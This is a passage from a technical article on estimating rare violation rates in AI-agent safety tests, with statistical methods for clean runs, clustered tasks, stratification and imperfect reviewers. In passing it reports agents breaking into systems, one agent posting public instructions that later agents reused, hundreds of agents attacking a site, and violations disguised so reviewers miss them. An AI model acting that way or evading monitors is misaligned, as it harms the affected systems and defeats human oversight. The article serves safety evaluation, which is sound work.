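| How many clean runs would exclude this rate at 95% confidence? | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| If this is the true rate, how many runs give a 95% chance of seeing a violation? | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| How many runs give an 80% chance of showing that a new model has halved this rate? | About 37,000 per model | About 371,000 per model |

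Ruling out a rate with 95% confidence takes the same number of runs as having a 95% chance of seeing at least one case at that rate, because both numbers come from (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Drug researchers usually want to see a case, and *Rare adverse events in clinical trials* (Onakpoya, 2017) uses the rule of three for that purpose. An evaluator who wants several examples to study needs more runs, which can be calculated with the Poisson multipliers. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a 95% chance of seeing at least two violations takes about 4,740 runs, and at least three takes about 6,300.

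Showing that a new model has a lower violation rate than an old one takes many more runs than bounding a single rate, because both rates are uncertain. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability takes about 3,679 runs of each model, whereas excluding a rate of 1% takes 299 runs without a violation. In 3,679 runs, the old model would have about 37 violations and the new one about 18. Collecting that many cases takes more runs when violations are rarer.

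A test sized by the rule of three will also often fail when the agent meets the target, unless the true rate is far below it. Suppose an evaluator plans 2,995 runs to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, and the true rate is 1 in 2,000. The chance that all 2,995 runs are clean is 0.9995^2,995, or 22%. In the other 78% of cases, at least one violation appears and the test fails to show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. For a 90% chance of a clean test, the true rate would have to be about 28 times lower than the target.

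The solution is to plan for a few violations. The evaluator decides in advance how many the test can contain and still pass, then uses the matching multiplier to set the number of runs. For a target of 1 in 1,000, the choices look like this:

| Violations allowed | Runs needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
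| 0 | 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 7,750 | 46% | 99% |
| 12 | 19,440 | 82% | Over 99% |

In every row, an agent with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing. If the evaluator expects a rate far below the target, allowing one violation is worthwhile, because it cuts the chance of an undeserved failure from 26% to 8% with 58% more runs. If the rate may be as high as half the target, an 80% chance of passing requires more than six times as many runs as the rule of three gives.

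An evaluator who sees a violation in a test that allowed none can still report an upper bound on the rate. For one violation in 2,995 runs, the bound is 4.74/2,995, or about 1 in 630. Adding runs until the bound drops below the target would require a different calculation, because the evaluator would be choosing when to stop after seeing the results.

### How far a clean result shifts the odds

An upper bound shows which rates are hard to reconcile with the data, but a decision often depends on whether an agent's rate is worrying or acceptable. Kaur's paper deals with this kind of choice in red-teaming, where testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Most of its examples are sets of prompts given to a chatbot, but the same mathematics applies to agent runs.

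Kaur compares a worrying rate, p, with an acceptable rate half as high. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean test at the worrying rate divided by its probability at the acceptable one:

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n, or about e^(−np/2)

Multiplying the earlier odds on the worrying rate by this ratio gives the new odds. AdvBench contains 520 harmful requests. If the worrying rate is 1 in 1,000, a clean result on all 520 gives a ratio of 0.77, so someone who thought the two rates equally likely would lower their probability of the worrying one from 50% to about 44%. If the worrying rate is 1 in 100, the same result would lower that probability to about 7%.

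Kaur tabulates the number of clean trials needed for shifts of different sizes, alongside the number that excludes the worrying rate at 95% confidence:

| What a clean result achieves | Worrying rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds on the worrying rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Excludes the worrying rate at 95% confidence | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
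| Cuts the odds to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts the odds to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The size of the shift the evaluator needs depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. If the two rates seem equally likely at the start, and releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, the odds on the unsafe rate must fall by a factor of 100 before release makes sense. In the invented example, 100,000 clean runs cut the odds on a rate of 1 in 10,000 by a factor of nearly 150, but they cut the odds on a rate of 1 in 100,000 by a factor of only 1.6, which would lower a probability of 50% to about 38%.

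Kaur then considers a budget capped at 100,000 runs. If the worrying rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a test that finds no unsanctioned actions cannot halve the odds that the agent acts at that rate rather than at an acceptable one. Kaur calls this an impossibility result, and the mathematics is sound, but the limit depends on several choices. If the evaluator needs to cut the odds tenfold, the limit rises to 4.6 in 100,000. If the acceptable rate is close to zero instead of half the worrying rate, the limit for halving the odds falls to 0.7 in 100,000. A budget of a million runs would lower each limit tenfold, and Anthropic's July search already covered 141,006 runs.

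Kaur claims that ordinary tests are informative about common problems. The paper examines eight public test sets of between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Seven are large enough to exclude a rate of 1 in 100 at 95% confidence, but none is large enough to exclude 1 in 1,000. Developers could publish such bounds from data they already have, but Kaur found only one harmful-behaviour rate with an exact numerator and denominator in nine of their public documents.

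Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure. With 520 trials, this is true when the worrying rate is above about 1.3 in 1,000. But at a worrying rate of 1 in 100, 520 trials should produce about five failures, so seeing only one is also evidence for the lower rate, though weaker evidence than seeing none. A single reproducible violation proves that the agent is capable of the behaviour, and no number of clean runs can disprove that.

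Below the limit, better-designed tests help more than extra runs. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that would provoke harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the worrying rate is 1 in 1,000, one failed campaign would provide as much evidence as about 4,400 clean trials. These percentages are illustrative, and an evaluator would have to measure the real ones by trying the same campaign on models known to be unsafe and models known to be safe. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the testers adapt each prompt to the last reply.

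### The older limit from software engineering

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered flight software that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. Such software would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Testers running a single copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait an average of 114 years.

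Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian reasoning. If engineers start with no useful knowledge about a program and it runs for some period without failure, it has only an even chance of running that long again without failure. A uniform prior likewise gives the invented developer about a 50% chance that the next 100,000 runs will all be clean.

These findings are consistent with Kaur's claim, because in all three papers, as the rate falls, the required number of trials grows in the same way. The papers consider different rates, however. Kaur's limit of 1.4 in 100,000 is per trial, whereas the flight software in Butler and Finelli's example would fail about once in 10 billion hours. If an agent's runs last an hour each, a rate of 1 in 100,000 per run is 100,000 times the failure rate that Butler and Finelli thought impossible to test.

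Agents are also easier to test in bulk than flight software was in 1993. Excluding a rate of 1 in a million takes about 3 million clean runs. If each run lasts an hour and 10,000 run in parallel, the test takes less than two weeks. Excluding 1 in a billion would take 34 years at the same pace. Butler and Finelli also considered systems that are easier to test, and calculated that testers could verify even an extremely reliable one if it handled only one input a day and each input took a tenth of a second to test. They added that testers must check whether each answer is correct, which can take longer than producing it.

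Testing cars on the road is much slower. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in the RAND study *Driving to Safety*, estimated that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries. Existing fleets would need decades or even centuries to drive that far, so they concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence.

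One response is to design the agent's environment so that safety doesn't depend on an extremely low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini cite guidance for Britain's nuclear industry that told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. The plant then needed separate safety mechanisms to cover the remaining risk. For an agent, the equivalent would be a network that blocks its attempts to connect to outsiders.

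In *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and on how much testing is practical. They rejected the fixed limit that others had credited to them, often 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Faster computers had made very long tests possible, which made other doubts more important, such as whether the test set-up and the method of recognising failures could be trusted. The invented developer could extend its test to 3 million runs and, if all were clean, report a bound of 1 in a million. But if its reviewers could not recognise a certain kind of violation, they would count none of that kind however often it happened.

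## Runs that are repeated, linked or unlike one another

The hypothetical developer's upper bound of 3 in 100,000 assumes 100,000 independent runs. Suppose the developer had written 2,000 tasks and run the agent 50 times on each. All 50 runs of a task share the same instructions, files and obstacles, so each repeat adds less information than a run of a new task. If every task either always led to a violation or never did, the 98,000 repeats would add no information.

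Agents tend to behave similarly each time they run the same task. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that agents given the same task ten times mostly used the same sequence of tools and varied only details such as search queries and date formats. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), Zhou, Wen and colleagues gave 16 models 99 programming problems and ran each problem five times per prompt. On about 80% of the problems, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five.

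### How repeats shrink the sample

The usual measure of this similarity is the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks rather than chance differences between runs of the same task. It ranges from 0, when two runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, to 1, when every run of a task ends the same way.

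To see what ρ does to an estimate, score each run 1 if it contains a violation and 0 if it does not, and call the variance of that score σ². For m independent runs, the variance of the total would be mσ². When the runs share a task, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of runs adds a covariance of ρσ², so the variance becomes:

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The term in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective number of runs, which is the number of independent runs that would carry the same information. With 50 runs per task and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The developer's 100,000 runs then carry as much information as about 29,000 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to about 1 in 10,000.

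| ρ | Design effect | Effective number of runs | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.49 | About 67,000 | 4.5 in 100,000 |
| 0.05 | 3.45 | About 29,000 | 10 in 100,000 |
| 0.2 | 10.8 | About 9,300 | 32 in 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | About 3,900 | 76 in 100,000 |
| 1 | 50 | 2,000 | 150 in 100,000, or 1.5 in 1,000 |

If the number of runs varies by task, m can be the average number per task. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* recommends using the average when the numbers are similar, and the largest number as a cautious choice.

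This correction applies when the developer wants to know about other tasks of the same kind. For the 2,000 tasks themselves, the original bound of 3 in 100,000 still holds. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. When Zhou and colleagues treated all the runs as independent, their interval was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the 99 problems in the test.

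For a fixed number of runs, new tasks are therefore more informative than repeats. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) consider a budget of 400 runs when the variance between tasks is five times the variance within them. Running each of 100 tasks four times gives a standard error 68% lower than running each of ten tasks 40 times. But the paper also recommends a confidence interval that treats every run as independent, a method that Zhou and colleagues found to be wrong for both purposes.

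Tasks cost money to write, however, so some repetition can still be worthwhile. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the most efficient number of runs per task, which can be written as:

√[(1 − ρ)/ρ × (cost of writing a task ÷ cost of a run)]

If a task costs as much as 100 runs and ρ is 0.05, the best number of runs per task is about 44, so the developer's 50 is reasonable. If ρ were 0.74, the median in their programming data, the best number would be about six.

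### Choosing a correlation when there are no violations

When every score is 0, the developer cannot estimate the correlation ρ from its own runs, because ρ is a ratio of two variances and both are 0. The developer has to get ρ from another source or use a method that does not need it.

One option is to use the ρ estimated for a more common behaviour, such as reading files outside the task's folder. This value will often be too high, because correlations tend to shrink as outcomes become rarer. Gulliford, Adams and colleagues (2005), in *Intraclass correlation coefficient and outcome prevalence are associated in clustered binary data*, examined 188 correlations between patients of the same British general practice. Their fitted line predicts a ρ of 0.075 for an outcome that affects 40% of patients and 0.008 for one that affects 1%.

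The pattern of rarer outcomes having a lower ρ has exceptions. Haddad, Sousa and colleagues (2012), in *Intraclass correlation coefficients in the Brazilian network for surveillance*, studied women with severe complications of pregnancy in 27 hospitals. Uterine rupture affected 0.3% of them and had a ρ of 0.005, while haemorrhage after birth affected 12.5% and had a ρ of 0.248. But difficulty reaching care because of geography affected only 2.4% and had a ρ of 0.352, presumably because it depends so much on where the hospital is. A rare violation that depends on one badly built exercise would also have a high ρ.

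The few figures for agents are also much higher than the medical ones. Mustahsan and colleagues tested GPT-4o with web search on GAIA, whose questions require several steps and tools. ρ was between 0.56 and 0.66 on the two easier levels, and still 0.304 on the hardest, where the model answered only 6.6% of questions correctly.

*In cluster randomised trials with binary outcomes* (Chatfield and Farewell, 2019) argues that the overall prevalence in such trials limits the plausible values of ρ. For a violation rate of 1 in 10,000, ρ would then be at most about 0.0001, and the developer could ignore the design effect. But it would be unsafe to assume such a limit for an evaluation corpus in which most tasks carry no risk and a few carry a lot, because the limit makes sense for clusters that vary around a common level, as hospitals often do.

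A second option is to report the bound for a range of correlations. The range can be based on how often the agent commits violations on risky tasks, because ρ is roughly equal to that rate when violations come from a few such tasks. If the agent commits a violation in 5% of its runs on risky tasks and never on the others, ρ is about 0.05. In AISI's test, 21% of the runs with Mythos 5 contained a violation, which suggests including 0.2 in the range. The developer might therefore report a bound of 4.5 to 32 in 100,000 for correlations from 0.01 to 0.2.

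The third option is to count tasks instead of runs, which requires no estimate of ρ. None of the 2,000 tasks produced a violation in 50 runs, so at 95% confidence no more than 1.5 in 1,000 similar tasks would produce one in 50 runs. The rate per run cannot exceed the rate per task, so this is also an upper bound on the rate per run. It is shown in the last row of the table and is probably far too high.

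Vets plan surveys of animal disease in a similar way. In *Preparation for a potential outbreak of bluetongue virus in Ireland*, the survey has to detect infection if 5% of herds are infected and 30% of the animals in an infected herd carry the virus. Testing nine animals per herd detects an infected herd about 96% of the time, and the survey needs 62 herds. An evaluator might want to detect risky tasks that make up 1 in 1,000 tasks and lead to a violation in 5% of runs. That would take 59 runs of each of about 3,150 tasks, or a single run of each of about 60,000 tasks. The second plan uses a third as many runs but 19 times as many tasks.

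The developer should report the range alongside the bound from counting tasks. A borrowed correlation can help narrow the range but is too uncertain to use alone.

### Shared faults and agents that influence each other

In Anthropic's July search, four of the six runs with a break-in were repeats of the same exercise, whose fictional target happened to share its name with a real company's website. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a standard error formula for clustered data that adds a term for every pair of runs in the same cluster. The four related break-ins form 12 ordered pairs, so the variance is proportional to 6 + 12 = 18 instead of 6, a design effect of 3.

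The search then gives about as much information as 47,000 independent runs with two break-ins. The 95% range becomes roughly 0.5 to 15 break-ins per 100,000 runs, compared with 1.6 to 9.3 if all six break-ins were independent. Even the wider range is rough, because only three exercises contributed to it.

Those three exercises were not independent either. They shared an open internet connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the partner company that built them. Correcting for repeats of the same task does not account for this shared cause, because the correction treats different exercises as unrelated.

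All runs in an environment share its faults. *Can the buck always be passed to the highest level of clustering?* gives the example of village size, which has a correlation of 1 because it is the same for everyone in a village. An open internet connection is similar if every run in an environment has it. The agent's response to the connection may still vary, but even a weak correlation matters when each environment contains thousands of runs. Suppose the developer's 100,000 runs were spread over 20 environments, with 5,000 in each and a correlation of 0.01 between runs in the same environment. The design effect is 1 + 4,999 × 0.01, or about 51, and the upper bound rises to about 1.5 in 1,000. If all the runs were in one environment, the developer would have no evidence about how the rate varies between environments.

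Agents can also influence one another. During AISI's test, one agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used these instructions. The earlier agent's violations partly caused theirs, so the number of runs with a violation depended on the order of the runs and on what material from earlier runs was still online.

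If each violation leads to an average of r further violations in other runs, and r is below 1, each original violation starts a chain that averages 1/(1 − r) violations, including the original. At r = 0.5, the average is two, so isolating the runs would prevent half of the violations. At r = 1 or more, a chain could continue until no agents were left to join it. Something like this may have happened in the OpenAI case, in which about 700 of the agents that shared a message board attacked Hugging Face.

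A clean corpus gives no information about r, because it contains no violations that other agents could build on. The upper bound therefore covers only original violations. If that bound is 10 in 100,000 and r is 0.5, the total rate could be as high as 20 in 100,000.

The best remedy is to isolate the runs by blocking communication between agents and deleting accounts and files after each run. If the runs are already finished, the evaluator should treat all runs that could have influenced one another as one cluster, even if they involved different tasks. The evaluator can also report original and follow-on violations separately. All the behaviour AISI found took place between 25 and 28 July, so a cautious analyst might treat the whole test as one cluster. The test would still show that the behaviour is possible, but it would give no reliable range for the rate in other tests.

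### When some runs are riskier than others

Even if all the runs are independent, a single overall rate can hide a small group of runs with a much higher rate. Suppose the developer's 100,000 clean runs include three kinds of work, but in different proportions than in its customers' work. For simplicity, this example ignores the design effect.

| Kind of work | Clean runs in the test | Upper bound for this kind | Share of customers' runs |
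|---|---|---|---|
| Editing code | 97,000 | 3.1 in 100,000 | 80% |
| Installing software | 2,500 | 1.2 in 1,000 | 15% |
| Managing live servers | 500 | 6 in 1,000 | 5% |

If the agent commits a violation in 1 in 200 server runs and never in the others, the developer has about an 8% chance (0.995^500) of seeing no violations in the 500 server runs. But if customers start a million runs a day, 50,000 of them would be server runs, and about 250 of those would contain a violation. From the pooled bound of 3 in 100,000, the developer would have expected at most 30 a day.

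Calculating a separate rate for each group is called stratification. To estimate the rate for customers, the developer multiplies each group's rate by its share of customers' runs and adds the results, which is called weighting to a target mix. If reviewers had found two violations, both in server runs, the pooled rate would be 2 in 100,000, but the weighted rate would be 5% of 2/500, or 20 in 100,000.

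With no violations, the weighted estimate is zero, so the developer needs an upper bound. Multiplying the three bounds by their shares and adding them gives about 5 in 10,000, but sums of bounds are too high. A better method is to divide the number of runs in each group by that group's share of the target mix, then apply the rule of three to the smallest result. The smallest is 500/0.05 = 10,000, for server runs, because a random sample of 10,000 customer runs would contain about 500 server runs. The upper bound for customers is therefore 3 in 10,000, ten times the pooled bound.

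Adding more runs in the same proportions would be an inefficient way to lower the bound. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) points out that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. If the developer had divided the same 100,000 runs in the customers' proportions, including 5,000 server runs, the bound would have been 3 in 100,000.

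*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's simulations of ordinary use become imprecise when a behaviour is rare enough. Instead of matching the mix of customer use, an evaluator who mainly wants to learn about server work should run a larger share of it than customers do, then use the weights to correct the overall rate.

Evaluators should settle both the groups and the definition of a violation before anyone looks at the results. They should base the groups on features known before a run starts, such as the model, the task and the agent's permissions.

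### Error bars for small and clustered tests

When there are many groups, some will have too few runs for a useful separate estimate. Hierarchical models deal with this by estimating all the groups together. The simplest is the beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own violation rate, drawn from a beta distribution. The mean of the distribution is the overall rate, and ρ determines how widely the tasks' rates differ.

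For the developer's 2,000 tasks with 50 clean runs each, the beta-binomial model gives an upper bound of 6 in 100,000 at ρ = 0.05, compared with 10 in 100,000 from the design effect. At ρ = 0.5, the beta-binomial bound is 33 in 100,000 and the design-effect bound is 76. The design effect is more cautious because it corrects the variance, whereas the bound depends on the chance of seeing no violations. The beta-binomial bound also depends on the assumed distribution of risk across tasks. If all the risk lies in a few tasks that each lead to a violation in 5% of their runs, the bound is about 8 in 100,000. The developer has seen no violations and so cannot tell which distribution is right, which makes the design effect the safer default.

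*Adding Error Bars to Evals* brought clustered standard errors from the social sciences to language-model testing in 2024. A few months later, in *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of small datasets with known success rates and checked how often each method's interval contained the true rate. On these datasets, ordinary and clustered standard errors both gave intervals that were too narrow. For clustered questions, only a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model was reliable at every sample size they tried.

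An evaluator of rare violations should not adopt that model's default settings unchanged. Bowyer and colleagues gave the parameter that controls differences between tasks an average value of 1, which corresponds to ρ = 0.5, and used a uniform prior for the overall success rate. These choices are sensible for a test of ability, but when the data contain no violations, the assumed ρ largely determines the bound.

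*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general framework, developed at AISI, that can represent runs within tasks, tasks within subject areas and several models at once. It is designed to work even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation by using partial pooling, which pulls each group's estimate towards the overall average, most strongly for groups with little data.

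Suppose the overall rate is 1 in 1,000 and a partial pooling model gives that rate as much weight as 1,000 runs. A group with 2 violations in 500 runs has an observed rate of 4 in 1,000, but its pooled estimate is (1 + 2)/(1,000 + 500), or 2 in 1,000. A group with 200 violations in 50,000 runs has the same observed rate, but its estimate falls only to 3.9 in 1,000. Partial pooling usually makes estimates more accurate on average. In a search for rare violations, however, the small group may be the dangerous one, and pooling has halved its estimated rate. Evaluators should therefore publish each group's raw counts beside the pooled estimates.

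In tests of 22 language models, NIST likewise found that hierarchical models often gave narrower intervals than simpler methods, but they require more assumptions. Frequentist software is also available. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) introduces one such package, evalstats, but does not report a validation of the package's intervals for repeated runs.

Some newer methods also determine when to stop repeating a task. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a hierarchical model that can stop early on tasks where an AI model's behaviour is consistent. This saves money when the aim is to measure ability, but consistency is a poor reason to stop a search for rare violations. A task that leads to a violation in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of producing none in its first 20 runs.

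## How missed and false findings change the estimate

The hypothetical developer's bound of about 1 in 10,000 allows for repeated runs, but it assumes that reviewers found every violation in the 100,000 transcripts. Real reviewers miss some violations, which makes the rate look too low, and flag some clean runs, which makes it look too high. An evaluator who knows how often each error happens can estimate the true rate from the share of flagged runs.

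### From the flagged rate to the true rate

Suppose a share p of all runs contain a violation. The reviewer flags a fraction of these equal to its sensitivity. The remaining 1 − p of the runs are clean, and the reviewer wrongly flags a fraction of them equal to 1 − specificity. Adding the two groups gives:

flagged rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives:

p = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

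This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. In an earlier study, a test of the same kind had detected 208 of 221 infections and correctly given negative results to 31 of 32 people without HIV. Correcting for those error rates lowers the estimate to 2.4%.

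The standard error of that estimate is 3.7 percentage points, so a rough 95% range runs from below zero to almost 10%. About four-fifths of the variance comes from the specificity, which was estimated from only 32 people. The uncertainty also grows as the denominator shrinks. If a reviewer flags clean runs as often as runs with violations, the denominator is zero and the flagged rate cannot be used to estimate p.

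### Why the correction can turn negative

The numerator of the correction is the flagged rate minus the false-alarm rate. When violations are rare, the two rates are almost equal, so a small error in either can make the difference negative.

If the true rate is 1 in 100,000 and the reviewer's specificity is 99.9%, then 100,000 runs will produce about one violation and about 100 false alarms. By chance, the number of false alarms will typically vary between 80 and 120. With a sensitivity of 60%, 110 flags give a corrected rate of 17 in 100,000, and 90 flags give minus 17 in 100,000. Nearly half of such tests would produce a negative estimate, even if the evaluator knew the reviewer's error rates exactly.

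In practice, the evaluator has to estimate those error rates. If it believed the specificity was 99.95% when it was actually 99.9%, its corrected rate would average 84 in 100,000, which is 84 times the true rate. To know the false-alarm rate to within 1 in 100,000, it would need to test the reviewer on almost 40 million clean runs.

Analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero. Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, simulated nearly a million surveys and found that 4% of corrected estimates fell below zero or above 100%. Such impossible estimates are much more common when events are rare, but the simulations included hardly any very rare conditions because the true rates were drawn evenly from 0% to 100%. The traditional confidence intervals they tested contained the true rate far less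 often than the intended 95%. A Bayesian model and a newer interval by Lang and Reiczigel came close to 95%.

The intervals are poor partly because most traditional methods treat sensitivity and specificity as known. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) criticises the same fault in COVID-19 surveys. An evaluator who gets a negative estimate should first check that the reviewer's error rates apply to these runs. Flor and colleagues suggest leaving the data uncorrected until that is clear. If the error rates apply, the evaluator can report an upper limit from one of the two reliable methods instead of reporting zero.

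### Confirming every flag

A better solution is to remove the false alarms. Reading 100 flagged transcripts is a small job compared with running 100,000 agents, so the developer can have people examine every flag and count only the violations they confirm. The specificity of the whole process is then close to 100%, and the correction becomes:

p = confirmed rate / sensitivity

The same reasoning gives a new version of the rule of three. Each run has a probability of p × sensitivity of adding a confirmed violation, so the chance of finding none in n runs is (1 − p × sensitivity)^n. Setting this to 5% gives:

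upper bound = 3 / (n × sensitivity)

Reviewing 100,000 runs at 60% sensitivity is equivalent to reviewing 60,000 runs perfectly. The third column below uses the 29,000 effective runs that remain after adjusting for repeated tasks.

| Sensitivity | Upper bound from 100,000 independent runs | Upper bound from 29,000 effective runs | Independent clean runs needed to exclude 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
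| 100% | 3.0 in 100,000 | 1.0 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 95% | 3.2 in 100,000 | 1.1 in 10,000 | 31,600 |
| 60% | 5.0 in 100,000 | 1.7 in 10,000 | 50,000 |
| 30% | 10 in 100,000 | 3.4 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 10% | 30 in 100,000 | 10 in 10,000 | 300,000 |

At 60% sensitivity, the developer's bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.7 in 10,000. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, made a similar allowance when planning a search for faults in tests of agents. To exclude a fault rate of 5%, they required the same numbers of clean transcripts as the formula gives: about 75 from human reviewers, assuming 80% sensitivity, and about 120 from automated scanners, assuming 50%.

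The sensitivity in the formula must be that of the whole review process. If an automated scan flags 75% of violations and people then recognise 80% of the flagged ones, the process finds 60% of all violations.

A fault between the stages can reduce sensitivity to zero. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an agent that takes food and drink orders, with a language model as its judge. An automatic gate meant to stop faulty versions failed none of 100 test conversations, in which human review confirmed 23 defects. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate again failed none. The gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks, and nobody had connected it to the judge's scores.

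Zhang and colleagues conclude that a zero from such a gate cannot bound the true rate without independent evidence from people. A process that has found 0 of 23 known defects may have a sensitivity of zero, in which case 3/(n × sensitivity) has no upper limit. A clean result supports a bound only after the process has found some known violations.

### When the sensitivity is itself an estimate

Suppose the developer tests its review process on 100 transcripts known to contain violations, and it finds 60 of them. The exact 95% range for the sensitivity is about 50% to 70%. Using 60% in the formula ignores the chance that the process did unusually well on those 100 transcripts.

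The developer can allow for this by splitting the 5% chance of error in half. It allows 2.5% for the chance that the runs contained detectable violations at a higher rate than a count of zero suggests, which raises the multiplier from 3.00 to 3.69. It allows the other 2.5% for the chance that it has overestimated the sensitivity, and so uses the lower end of the range, 49.7%. The bound becomes:

3.69 / (29,000 × 0.497) = about 2.6 in 10,000

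The chance that either allowance fails is at most 5%, so this is still an upper bound at 95% confidence. It is cautious because it guards against bad luck in both places at once. The Bayesian model of Flor and colleagues, with specificity set to 100%, gives a limit of about 1.8 in 10,000 for the same data. That limit depends on a uniform prior for the violation rate.

Testing the reviewer on only a few known violations raises the bound considerably. If the process had found 6 of 10 known violations, the bound would be 4.9 in 10,000. Finding 600 of 1,000 would lower it only to 2.2 in 10,000, so collecting far more than 100 known violations would help little.

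### Violations that are harder to find

Even a precise estimate of sensitivity is misleading if the known violations are easier to find than the real ones. Suppose 80 of the developer's 100 known cases were obvious, such as an attack command in the transcript, and the process found 58 of them. In the other 20, the agent had disguised what it was doing, and the process found 2. The overall sensitivity is 60%, but it is only 10% for disguised violations. The upper bound on the rate of disguised violations is about 1 in 1,000, before allowing for the uncertainty from having only 20 test cases.

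The overall bound also changes if real runs contain a different mix of violations. If half of all real violations were disguised, the process would find about 41% of all violations, and the simple bound would rise from 1.7 to 2.5 in 10,000. Noren, Meldau and Ellenius (2025), in *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition*, warn about this problem in drug safety, where detection software can look better than it is because its test set lacks difficult cases.

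Some violations are hard to catch because they develop over many steps. The judge that Zhang and colleagues studied was better at catching problems visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic, than problems that required comparing several turns, such as an item in a customer's basket that the customer hadn't asked for. An agent's attack may also consist of steps that each look harmless.

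Mohl and colleagues found that their scanners generally flagged a fault more often when human graders considered it more serious, so severe violations are not always harder to find. But those faults were in the tests themselves, and nobody was trying to hide them. An evaluator should estimate sensitivity separately for each severity level and for disguised violations, and use the lowest plausible figure for any group with too few known cases for a reliable estimate.

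### How a better reviewer can make a model look worse

Comparisons go wrong when reviewers find a larger share of one model's violations than of another's. Suppose a developer reviewed its old model with a keyword filter and its new model with a much better process:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| True violations in 100,000 runs | 20 | 10 |
| Sensitivity of the review | 30% | 90% |
| Confirmed violations | 6 | 9 |
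| Estimate after correction | 20 | 10 |

The new model commits half as many violations but has 50% more confirmed ones. Dividing each model's confirmed count by the detection sensitivity for that model ranks the two correctly. Dividing both counts by the average sensitivity of 60% would give 10 for the old model and 15 for the new one, so the safer model would still look worse.

Using the same reviewer for both models removes only part of the problem, because one model's violations may be easier to spot, for example if it describes its plans openly in its written reasoning. Edwards and colleagues therefore recommend applying the correction separately within each group, unless there is good reason to think the error rates are the same.

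*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a shared correction can fail badly when false alarms remain in the data. The test used a language model to judge two others' accuracy on biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge's uncorrected verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and a Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% range of 19 to 49 points.

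The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is the denominator of the correction, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Correcting each model separately avoided the confident wrong answer, but the range for the difference ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

Fiedler recommends publishing this denominator for every model, along with the difference between models and its confidence interval. A small difference alone does not justify a shared correction. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in the judge's reliability between the two models included zero. The models were almost equally accurate on these questions, yet the shared correction still put Gemma clearly behind.

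### Runs that ended before their outcome was known

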